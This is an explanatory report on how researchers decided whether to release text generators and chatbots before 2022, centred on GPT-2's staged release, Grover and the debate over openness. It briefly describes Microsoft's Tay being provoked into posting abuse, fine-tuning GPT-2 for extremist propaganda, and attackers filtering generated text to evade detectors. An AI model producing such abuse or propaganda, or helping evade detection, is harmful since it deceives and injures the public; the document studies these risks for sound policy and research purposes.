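# How researchers decided whether to release chatbots and text generators before 2022, and whether they foresaw the harms

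## Text generators, chatbots and the meaning of release before 2022

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Between 2016 and 2021, research groups at companies and universities used such models to build text generators, which continue a passage that a person has begun, and chatbots, which reply to a person in open-ended conversation. Each group then had to decide whether to publish a paper describing the work, the program itself, a web page where people could try it, or nothing. No government regulated that choice. Some groups began to write down their reasons, which can now be compared with what happened afterwards.

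### How the models work

GPT-2, a text generator that the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced in February 2019, is a convenient example because its makers described it plainly. At its core is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it. Researchers call these numbers parameters when they count them and weights when they talk about their values. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Training sets the values. The developers feed the network text with the next word hidden, compare its prediction with the word that really came next, and nudge the weights towards a better guess, over and over. Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of a whole passage:

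P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The text used to train a text generator is called its training data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that introduced GPT-2, reports that the model was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The developers chose pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, if the link had earned at least three points from other users. That filter measured whether people liked a page and did not check whether it was true or civil.

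A trained network produces only probabilities for the next word. In a further step called decoding, separate code uses them to pick a word, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. OpenAI produced its samples with a method that keeps only the most probable words and picks among them at random. Because each word is chosen this way, the same opening leads to different continuations. The developers needed a few tries to get a good one, and on familiar subjects such as Brexit about half the attempts were reasonable. In some of the failures, the model wrote about fires burning under water.

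Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews with a chosen star rating and product category, a capability that could be used for fraud. Much of the argument about release concerns the weights because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model in this way, change the decoding or remove a filter, and the maker cannot prevent it.

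A dialogue model uses the same mathematics but differs in its data and purpose. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers usually build one. They train a network on large collections of exchanges from Twitter, Reddit or film subtitles to produce a reply to the conversation so far, and may then fine-tune it on smaller, curated sets to teach it particular conversational skills. Microsoft's DialoGPT, Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot are all models of this kind.

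The difference between text generators and chatbots affects how their output can cause harm. A reader can judge a generated news article on its own, but a chatbot's reply of "I agree with you!" is harmless or vile depending on what the user has just typed. Dinan and colleagues also cited research in which people treated chatbots as a different kind of partner from a website or a computer. The researchers expected that people in a crisis might ask a chatbot for advice, which would rarely happen with a program that continues news stories.

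### Publishing as the default

In most AI research, release was a routine step that involved little deliberation. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, describes the routine, based on 42 interviews with members of the field between 2019 and 2021. Researchers train a model with some change to the usual method, test it on standard tasks, and submit a short paper to a conference. They put the code on a public site such as GitHub, where others can download it for free. If training takes weeks and thousands of dollars, most readers could not repeat the experiment with the code alone, so colleagues expect the researchers to upload the weights as well.

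Release lets other scientists check that a model performs as its authors claim, and build on it without starting again. It also helps the authors, because reviewers look kindly on a paper that links to its code, and hiring and promotion depend on publications. The 2021 guidelines of NeurIPS, the field's most prestigious conference, called it "best practice for responsible research to include code" when a main result rested on an experiment, using "responsible" to mean reproducible. Shevlane observed that risks to society had no specific role in this arrangement. Google and Facebook did not always comply with it, and kept some large datasets to themselves.

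### What a maker can release, and what control remains

A developer can release some parts of a system, such as the weights, training data, training code, decoding code or test records, and withhold others. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release practices from 2018 to 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The table below follows that order.

| Form of release | What outsiders receive | What the maker can still do |
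|---|---|---|
| Closed | At most a paper or an announcement | Everything, including keeping the model secret |
| Staged | Smaller models first, larger ones later | Delay or cancel the next step |
| Hosted, through a web page | A box to type in and the model's output | Watch use, filter, exclude users, switch the model off |
| Hosted, through a programming interface | The same from the user's own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | As above, and cap the number of requests |
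| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as the training data | Choose the first recipients; very little afterwards |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | Set licence terms, which are hard to enforce |

Staged release is hard to place on this scale because it describes when a model is released rather than how people can access it. The smallest GPT-2 model was downloadable the day OpenAI released it, and OpenAI could not recall it afterward. It still controlled access to the larger models. Solaiman classified GPT-2 by its original release method and noted that it might now count as downloadable.

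The biggest difference in the table is between the hosted and downloadable forms of release. With hosted access, the weights stay on the maker's computers, so the maker can see what people do and change the rules later. OpenAI offered GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, this way and prohibited customers from using it for targeted political messaging. Once people have the files on their own machines, the maker has to rely on them to follow such a rule. Restricting downloads to approved researchers helps somewhat, though Solaiman pointed out that those researchers might share the files with others. But hosted access also means that outsiders, who can only send questions to the model, learn much less about how it works and where it fails, and that the company decides who may use it.

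### What put the default in question

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot that posted on Twitter. Users found prompts that made it post abuse, and Microsoft shut it down. By that Friday the company's head of research was apologising for Tay's "offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. *Tay*, a BBC report by Lee on the apology, quoted the company taking full responsibility for "not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

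Microsoft never released Tay's weights, so the episode did not result from too much openness. The company had enough control to end it quickly but not to prevent it. Tay raised doubts about whether developers knew, before opening a chatbot to the public, what it would say when provoked. Dinan and colleagues later named one of their categories of harm after it, the instigator or Tay effect, in which the system itself produces the harmful content.

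The challenge to open publication came from the fear that ill-intentioned people might misuse a model that worked well. Shevlane traced the phrase "malicious use of AI" to a 2016 post by the researcher Ian Goodfellow, who thought that safety discussions focused too much on machines pursuing the wrong goals and too little on people with bad intentions. In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) treated the idea in full in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. According to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018), 26 authors from 14 institutions wrote the 100-page document after a two-day workshop in Oxford.

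Their argument about publishing was short. Sharing every new capability by default also puts better tools into the hands of attackers. Computer security had long had a way of dealing with this: people who find a flaw in an important system keep it quiet until the developers have had a chance to repair it. Might it be right, then, to hold back or delay some findings in AI? Brundage and colleagues did not answer. They proposed four things to investigate:

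- an assessment of risk before publication, in areas of special concern;
- "central access" services, through which customers use a model without receiving its technical details;
- sharing with a limited set of organisations that meet standards of security and ethics;
- lessons from other technologies that serve both good and harmful ends.

In OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), written for a wider audience, three of the co-authors singled out risk assessment and selective sharing. Selective sharing is a fairly exact description of what OpenAI did with GPT-3 two years later.

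Brundage and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their own case. They granted that openness lets researchers build on each other's work, and they doubted that limiting the spread of code could fully succeed, because not everyone would comply and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted. They also warned against using misuse as a cover for commercial secrecy, and asked anyone who held work back to explain why in public. That request closely describes the purpose of a release note, the passage in a paper or post where developers explain what they are publishing, what they are withholding and why.

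"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) covered only deliberate attempts to undermine somebody's security. It discussed generated text as a means of impersonating people and swaying public opinion. It did not cover harm that nobody intended, such as a program insulting its user or giving bad medical advice. By 2018, then, there were separate concerns about people misusing models and about models harming people without anyone intending it. The proposals for changing publication grew out of the concern about misuse.

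In the charter it adopted in 2018, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI laboratory was making this argument in public at the time. The sentence about publishing less does not specify how to choose which work to withhold, who decides, or how long to withhold it. OpenAI first had to answer these questions with GPT-2. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had helped write the 2018 document, were among those who signed the post announcing the model.

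The table lists the events in order. Two of the 2019 entries come from the timeline in OpenAI's six-month follow-up on GPT-2.

| Date | Model or document | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Tay | Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, which the company shut down within days |
| February 2018 | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | The paper asking whether to delay some publications |
| 2018 | OpenAI charter | A statement that the laboratory expected to publish less |
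| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI's text generator, released in four sizes over nine months |
| May 2019 | Hugging Face demo | A conversational program based on GPT-2, from a company that develops language software |
| May 2019 | Grover | A text generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI |
| 2019 | DialoGPT | Microsoft's dialogue model |
| 2020 | Meena, BlenderBot | Dialogue models from Google and Facebook |
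| May 2020 | GPT-3 | The paper on GPT-2's successor; hosted access followed |
| 2020 | NeurIPS impact statements | A requirement that authors discuss the societal consequences of their work |
| July 2021 | Framework by Dinan and colleagues | A method for deciding on the release of dialogue models, starting from the people affected and what they value |

### A yardstick for foresight

Sentences that seem to predict a later harm are easy to find in old documents and prove little, so it is fairer to distinguish three degrees of anticipation. Before release, developers may have *named* a harm in writing, *measured* it by testing the model for it, or *acted on* it by changing what they would release or to whom.

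Developers can name a harm and act on it without measuring it. In its February 2019 post, OpenAI named misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing, and it withheld the larger models in response. The post reported many scores for language ability but none for how useful the model would be to a propagandist. It also left out another kind of harm, listing "more capable dialogue agents" as a benefit without mentioning what such an agent might do to the person talking to it.

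Naming a harm deserves the least credit, since a long enough list of dangers will include almost anything. It should count for more when the authors also said who would be hurt and how.

Judging these release decisions also requires deciding which harms to count. Hundreds of millions of people now use commercial systems far more capable than the models of 2016 to 2021. If a swindler uses one of these systems to write phishing messages, that is a harm of the kind OpenAI named in 2019, but GPT-2 did not cause it, so it does not prove that OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2. It would also be a mistake to fault developers in 2020 for not testing against harms that depend on abilities their chatbots lacked or on a mass audience they never had.

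In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", but credited it with leading the company to release later systems step by step and learn from their use. He has an interest in that account, and even if it is right, it settles only whether GPT-2 was dangerous. OpenAI's 2019 post also forecast that such concerns might grow over time, and a senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the aim was partly to change publishing habits before the stakes became high, perhaps five years later. Dinan and colleagues also wrote that the consequences of releasing research might not be felt for years.

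Release decisions and forecasts are best judged separately. A decision to publish or withhold a particular model should be judged by what that model did, or could have done, when other people used it. A forecast about the technology can also be judged by what later systems did, if it was meant to look that far ahead.

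## Releasing a language model in stages: GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. On 14 February 2019 it released the smallest model, the code for generating text with it, and a paper on the work. It withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It released the other three models over the next nine months.

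| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What came out with the model | What OpenAI reported at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A paper and the code for generating text | Its own trials, including the generator of product reviews |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a first analysis of how to detect them | Many good uses of the smallest model; other groups able to train something similar |
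| 20 August | 774 million | A standard contract for sharing models with partners, and a technical report | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; readers found its text convincing; detection was hard |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text | No strong evidence of misuse |

These are the corrected sizes. In earlier posts, OpenAI listed the three smallest models as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so older accounts use different numbers for the same models.

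In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, so nobody outside the company could have known that it would release GPT-2 in four steps. It first used the term "staged release" in May, when it explained that the gaps between releases would give people time to assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and look at the effects of each release before the next.

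### The case for going slowly

The argument for staged release rests mostly on the fact that a group can publish a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one. Shevlane connected it to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980, in which people find out what a technology does to society only after it has spread too far for them to change course. OpenAI hoped to learn about the model's effects faster and spread it more slowly. The small model was weaker than the large one but worked the same way, so seeing who used it and what they tried to do with it would give OpenAI some idea of what to expect from the large one.

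Researchers at the software company Salesforce estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $250,000, while fine-tuning BERT, a comparable Google model, for a particular task cost about $3. They concluded that a model's makers have little influence over it, because anyone can cheaply turn it into something else. A member of OpenAI's policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap in costs. Robin argued that the few groups that can afford the training have real influence, and that they give it up when they upload the weights. OpenAI asked users of the small model to use it "responsibly", but Robin pointed out that nobody can enforce a licence against an authoritarian government.

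This argument depends on the assumptions that nobody yet knew whether GPT-2 was dangerous, that waiting a few months would do little harm, and that other groups would not publish an equivalent first. OpenAI acknowledged that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and that some researchers could reproduce its results. It expected only to limit how many organisations would do so at first, and to give everyone else time to talk.

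Some outsiders agreed that OpenAI should withhold the full model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. It was responding to critics who had compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which also makes fakes possible and which society has survived.

The weakest part of staged release is the inference from a smaller model to a larger one. If nobody abused the 124-million model because its text fell apart after a few sentences, that would be little evidence about a model whose text holds together for a page. OpenAI believed in May that the risk from the second model was higher than from the first and "substantially lower" than from the largest. Releasing smaller models first gives good warning if the danger rises smoothly with size, but poor warning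 if a model becomes useful to a propagandist only past some threshold of coherence. In February 2019 nobody knew which was true.

### How OpenAI's staff reached the decision

The public posts describe a judgement about risk. Shevlane's interviews add other motives, and they also show how informal the judgement was.

During 2018, people at OpenAI just played with the model. A senior member of staff, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, asked colleagues whether "deep fakes for text" were a worry. He recalled that most people, including himself, were confused. Some told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, in an airport, he generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted the results for his colleagues, noting how many attempts each sample had taken. The samples alarmed people much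 more than the earlier discussion.

In April, two months after the announcement, one of Cameron's colleagues on the policy team pointed out that they did not have nearly enough research to make good decisions about the larger models. Cameron said the remark "successfully freaked me out".

OpenAI's staff also wanted to set a precedent. One of them, who had worked on the 2018 document about malicious use, told Shevlane that talking about publication norms was easy and doing something was harder. With GPT-2, they had a chance to do something. Cameron described withholding it as partly symbolic: "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" He wanted the habit in place before stronger models arrived.

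Google's work partly influenced the timing. In January 2019 its researchers published a post on Transformer-XL, a related design, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues took this to mean that Google was close behind and would release such a model in the usual way. They thought OpenAI had to go public first if it wanted to shape how people talked about machine-written text.

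These recollections come from people with a stake in how the episode looks. They are still fairly believable, because a company that wanted to seem moved by safety alone would be unlikely to volunteer that it was also trying to get in ahead of Google. They also make the decision harder to judge, because OpenAI was partly practising for later releases. The practice would be worthwhile only if someone later put it to use, and in 2019 that depended on what other laboratories did.

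### An ability that is both new and risky

Withholding a model only makes sense if it can do something harmful that freely available models cannot. The laboratory therefore has to identify a particular ability and show that it is both new and risky, which Shevlane calls the identification problem. OpenAI had trouble doing this even for GPT-2, which was an unusually good candidate.

AI research moves in small steps, because researchers earn credit by the paper and have little reason to spend three years on one large result. It is hard to say which small step crosses a line. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 must be dangerous now because its perplexity on a standard test was 0.8 lower than the previous record. Perplexity measures how badly a passage surprises a model:

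perplexity = P(w₁, …, wₙ)^(−1/n)

Here P is the probability of the whole passage and n is the number of words. A perplexity of 17 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next word is the same as in a choice among 17 equally likely words. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 lowered the record from 18.3 to 17.48, a small improvement. The same table in OpenAI's announcement shows a much larger drop, from 99 to 8.6, on LAMBADA, a test that requires a model to predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. But accuracy on LAMBADA rose only from 59% to 63%, so whether the ability was new depends on which measure is used.

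The need to show novelty also narrows the list of harms. Shevlane gives the example of surveillance. A government could use GPT-2 to sift its citizens' messages, but Google had already released BERT, which could classify and search text about as well. Withholding GPT-2 would have made no visible difference to that danger, so it dropped out of the discussion. Any harm that older models already cause will be excluded for the same reason, however serious it is. OpenAI's February post concentrated on generating text because GPT-2 was clearly ahead there.

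Staging can correct some of this, because users find things that the makers did not look for. In 2021 OpenAI staged the release of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The staff had worried about surveillance. Users then discovered that they could use CLIP to steer an image generator towards any description they liked, a use that Robin said the staff had not thought much about.

Some researchers took OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as advertising, because calling the model dangerous also implied that it was capable, and academics already resented companies for taking too much of the credit. One wrote that the work was "straight down the middle" of mainstream language research and asked what withholding it could achieve. OpenAI added to the suspicion by briefing journalists before other scientists, and by moving away from being a non-profit and raising money that year.

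The charge of hype is almost impossible to settle by examining motives, because an honest warning and a boast would use the same words. A laboratory could avoid the charge by not disclosing what it had withheld, but Brundage and colleagues had asked in 2018 for a public explanation. Letting outsiders check whether the warning was justified would have been a better answer.

### The partners, and the researchers left out

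OpenAI did this on a small scale. From May it offered the two largest models to selected partners, and in its August post OpenAI named four:

- Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation takes people in.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies explored how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias in the model.
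- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned the model on specialised material.

Partners could use the model only for the agreed project and could not pass it on. Some received the weights, while others got only a secure page for generating samples. Everyone else had the published models and a set of sample texts from all four sizes, about 250,000 for each setting. Outsiders could use the samples to study what the larger models wrote, but they could not fine-tune those models or test them on new prompts.

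That left out most of the people who knew how such models worked, and many of them took offence. The AI researchers Shevlane interviewed thought that finding out what a model could do was their job, and that it was too much for any single laboratory. Robin replied that the important unknowns were about people. He thought that AI researchers, unlike experts on disinformation, had no idea where to begin on a question such as "how will this be used in East Africa to topple governments". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the website fast.ai the day after the announcement, leaned towards releasing the model but agreed that judging misuse takes a team that draws on several fields and knows their history.

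Robin was probably right about where the biggest gaps were. That is a reason to admit social scientists, but hardly a reason to admit so few people overall. Four research groups are a weak basis for forecasting what the world's propagandists would do. A doctoral student at Berkeley described the real difficulty to Shevlane. He said that open study shows whether people can misuse a model, but if they can, it is already too late.

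The restrictions also worked against OpenAI's purpose by giving capable people a reason to replicate the models it was holding back. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of the Grover paper, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group one of the middle models through a demonstration page, without the weights or control over how it picked its words. His group concluded that they could not do their research that way and trained their own model. Two graduate students at Brown University had also wanted to study GPT-2 but did not get access, so they built a copy and put it online in August.

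### The November decision, criterion by criterion

OpenAI never published a formula for deciding when to take the next step. In May it listed the things it had weighed:

- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, and how much human help that took;
- how soon others would train and publish something similar;
- evidence of use in the wild, and experts' guesses about uses that nobody could see;
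- demonstrations of harm, such as the review generator;
- demand for the model for good purposes;
- advice from outsiders.

OpenAI did not say how much each criterion counted or what threshold it had to meet, and said it was still uncertain about some of them. In August it added that it planned to publish the largest model in a few months, but that a partner's finding or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change that plan. The November post shows the results for the main criteria.

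*Signs of misuse.* OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 to help with spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. How much this lack of evidence means depends on who might have been misusing the model. In the technical report that accompanied the later release stages, OpenAI sorted possible abusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little of either, driven by ideology or curiosity. The middle tier was people with some programming skill who could build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The highest tier was well-funded, patient groups that often work for a state, which security specialists call advanced persistent threats.

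People in the two lower tiers tend to talk on forums that OpenAI could monitor, so a lack of discussion there was some evidence that they weren't planning to misuse the model. It was no evidence about state-backed groups, which do not announce their plans. Yet when Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, tried to persuade a German student not to publish a copy of GPT-2, he cited Russia's social media campaign during the annexation of Crimea as one example. Staged release could do least about state-backed groups because they can train their own models, and OpenAI acknowledged in November that motivated actors could do so. It could mainly slow down people in the middle tier, who could adapt a downloaded model but not make one.

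The Middlebury researchers, who were OpenAI's partners, had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. They found that extremists could misuse the model, which is close to what OpenAI had said in August might change its plan. OpenAI published the model anyway and did not explain why this finding wasn't enough to change the plan.

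Readers in a Cornell study found text from the largest model only slightly more credible than text from the model already public, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the largest one. That reasoning is sound for a single release, because people could already get nearly the same thing. But if a laboratory compares each release only with the last, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release looking too risky.

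OpenAI's detector caught most of the text GPT-2 generated, but not enough to be used alone. OpenAI treated this as a reason to publish the model's weights, which it said would help people build better detectors. It admitted that publishing its own detector would also help people who wanted to evade it.

*Benefits.* In May OpenAI had written enthusiastically about the small model's many good uses. Its August timeline included a program that completes computer code and a website where anyone could try GPT-2. The November post does not add up the benefits and compare them with the risks, and they seem unlikely to have influenced the decision much.

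In February, OpenAI had given biased language as one of its reasons for caution about releasing GPT-2. By November it had tested the model for biases about gender, race and religion, called the results incomplete, and published a short document warning users about these biases. The tests did not otherwise affect the release.

The clearest of the criteria was whether others already had such models. Other groups had published larger ones since August, and Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision. The last few weeks of waiting therefore look odd, since withholding the model no longer kept much from anyone. OpenAI said it had stuck to its "original staged release plan" to give the field a test case of the whole process, but the February post contains no such plan. By autumn, OpenAI was holding GPT-2 back mostly to demonstrate the process.

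### The dispute of 2025

Six years later, OpenAI gave a new explanation of its caution with GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect a single jump to artificial general intelligence, its term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, so it preferred iterative deployment, which means releasing each system and learning from its use before making the next.

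An earlier wording seems to have been harsher. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the passage as calling the caution "disproportionate" and saying that OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The published text now reads "initially didn't release".

Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and had since left OpenAI, objected publicly. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said "none of it" had rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly.

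The documents from 2019 support him on that point. OpenAI's February and August posts both forecast growing problems and don't mention a sudden leap. Their closest link to AGI is the sentence from the company's charter about publishing less. Cameron also told Shevlane that progress was fast and accelerating, which is a reason to start practising early whether or not it ends in a sudden leap.

OpenAI's account is more convincing when it describes the staged release as practice. Its staff did want to rehearse, and by the autumn they were holding back a model whose equivalents anyone could download. One of the policy's outside supporters, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, told the same German student that he did not expect the model itself to do much harm, and that the policy was valuable because it built a habit of caution. But calling the worries "outsized"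 relies on hindsight, because in February 2019 the staff had a model that startled them and no data on what others would do with it. Thezvi wrote that the worries look silly now only in hindsight. Clark has since warned against letting imagined future risks justify present policy, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

Brundage's "100%" is still too strong. In February, OpenAI announced that it was refusing to publish and promised to talk again. The incremental releases came later. Neither side dwelt on the fact that OpenAI released GPT-2 as files, whereas it now mostly offers hosted access. Thezvi described the point of the exercise as testing a model "while still being able to turn the damn thing off", which OpenAI could not do with any size it had published. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best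 when releases are frequent and differ only slightly. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps, and each model was two to three times the size of the one before.

Brundage was less concerned with the history than with what the new account of it might be used to excuse. He thought it set up a burden of proof under which anyone who urged caution would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". In May 2019 the burden had been on those who favored release, and OpenAI hoped that research on bias, detection and misuse would "give us the confidence" to publish the larger models. By November the results were mixed at best. The detector was not good enough to rely on, nobody had agreed on how to study bias, and a partner had shown that the model could be made to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI published the full model because it had found no strong evidence of misuse and because the last step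 in the staged release looked small. The burden of proof had thus begun to shift to those urging caution while Brundage was still at OpenAI.

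## The case for publishing models in full

On 19 February 2019, five days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, The Gradient published Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford and an editor of the magazine, thought OpenAI was right to worry about misuse but wrong to withhold the model because of it. Over the next two years, a university group, the software company Salesforce and a volunteer collective called EleutherAI all published large text generators and explained why. They gave several arguments, and an answer to one often doesn't address the others.

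### Checking results and building on them

Zhang credited much of AI's rapid progress to researchers sharing their programs, and feared that if a laboratory as influential as OpenAI stopped, others might follow. Outsiders also could not tell how much better GPT-2 was than the free alternatives. Google had tested BERT's design against that of GPT-2's predecessor at equal size, but OpenAI had published no such comparison for GPT-2 and had not fine-tuned it for tasks such as summarising.

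Zhang granted that nobody would doubt OpenAI's results, since it had earned trust with earlier open work. He worried more that a later laboratory might lie. His own essay shows how easily outsiders go wrong without a model to test. He judged GPT-2's unselected output from the wrong page of samples, and later added a correction that the correct samples were much closer to OpenAI's hand-picked stories.

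Salesforce gave the same scientific reason in September 2019 for releasing all the trained models of CTRL, a text generator with 1.63 billion parameters. CTRL takes a label such as "Horror" or "Reviews" and writes in that style. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) wrote in *CTRL* that openness and replicability are central to science.

This is a good argument for giving the weights to other scientists, but not for giving them to everyone. A laboratory could meet most of the need by giving the weights to any competent research group that asked. OpenAI's four partnerships fell far short of that.

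### A public that expects fakes

Zhang also argued that publication could protect people. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not save anyone from fallout, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let schoolchildren do the same, and society coped fairly well because everyone had heard of it.

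The Gradient's later reply objected that fakes had become easier to make. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out a separate problem, that constantly doubting what one reads is a burden and may lead people to distrust true information too.

A more basic problem is that researchers can warn people about a text generator without releasing it. OpenAI's announcement had already put GPT-2 in the news. Zhang answered that working programs reach people who never read research blogs. He cited a website that shows computer-generated faces, which became a hit because its maker could build on published code. That is a fair point, but a public demonstration page would warn people almost as well.

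Despite the absolute title of his piece, Zhang accepted that destructive technologies should stay restricted and that a short delay might be wise before releasing an especially dangerous deceptive one. If OpenAI thought GPT-2 was such a case, he wanted it to commit to a release date. In practice, he and OpenAI disagreed mainly about who had to justify further delay.

### Grover and its detector

The best-known evidence for openness came from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used threat modelling, a computer security practice in which defenders work out what an attacker would do and study it. They built the attacker's tool themselves, a text generator called Grover that writes news articles. Grover came in three sizes, with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters. It has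 the same design as GPT-2, but the researchers trained it on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 websites.

The researchers also trained Grover to treat an article as a set of fields: website, date, authors, headline and body. A user fills in some fields and Grover writes the others. Given a newspaper's web address and the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", it writes the article, makes up an author's name and can then improve the headline.

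To test whether readers would trust Grover's articles, the researchers collected 100 articles of each of four kinds: real news, Grover's version of real news, propaganda written by people, and Grover's version of that propaganda. Three paid raters scored each article from 1 to 3. Grover's news scored lower than real news, but its propaganda scored higher than the human-written propaganda, at 2.42 compared with 2.19 for overall trustworthiness.

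The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the result mostly reflects style and does not show that anyone changed their mind. Grover's articles also matched their headlines less closely than the human propagandists' articles did (2.64 against 2.85), which matters to someone with a particular message to spread.

The researchers then turned Grover into a detector. They added a layer that labels an article as written by a human or a machine, trained it on 5,000 articles of each kind, and tested it on 8,000 others. The largest version was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors. They concluded that Grover was the best defence against articles it had generated, and that there would be "little recourse" against attacks if developers kept generators private.

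The comparison is less clear than it appears from those two figures, because the detectors differed in size. The table shows the percentage of articles each detector labelled correctly when given them one at a time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Detector | Against the 1.5 billion Grover | Against the 355 million Grover | Against the 124 million Grover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 1.5 billion | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
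| Grover, 355 million | 79.5 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| BERT, 340 million | 68.0 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| Grover, 124 million | 71.3 | 79.4 | 90.0 |

On text from the largest generator, a Grover detector was about 9 percentage points more accurate than a GPT-2 detector of the same size. Making the Grover detector four times larger added another 12 points. So a defender needs a model that is both the right kind and about as large as the attacker's.

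In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Rowan Zellers argued that publication was fairly safe because a serious propagandist would not bother with Grover. Its largest version cost only $35,000 to train, and such a person could afford a much bigger model. This argument has a weakness, because defenders would then be using a small detector against a large generator. In the Grover tests, detectors in that position were 71% to 80% accurate. Zellers and colleagues nevertheless called Grover effective "even when the generator is much larger".

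Another of their experiments better supports publication. A defender facing a new propagandist will have only a few examples of that person's output, and with so few, the detector did little better than guessing. When the researchers added thousands of articles from a smaller Grover, accuracy rose to about 78%. Having a weaker version of the attacker's model therefore helps the defender, but by May 2019 OpenAI had already published two weaker versions of its largest GPT-2.

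### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI drew the opposite lesson from Grover. In August 2019 it said the propaganda result was one of the findings that had made it more cautious about releasing language models. It also thought detectors would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use, while existing ones reached the low to mid 90s.

An example shows why it required such high accuracy. Suppose a website checks 10,000 articles, of which machines wrote 100, and its detector correctly classifies 92% of each kind. It will catch 92 of the machine-written articles but also flag 792 that people wrote. With 99.9% accuracy, it would catch nearly all 100 and wrongly flag about 10.

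Attackers can also adapt by fine-tuning the generator, which lowers a detector's accuracy, or by producing many articles and keeping only those the detector doesn't flag. This filtering works best for attackers who have the detector. Shevlane and Dafoe reported that the Grover team tried this kind of filtering and found the surviving articles harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them.

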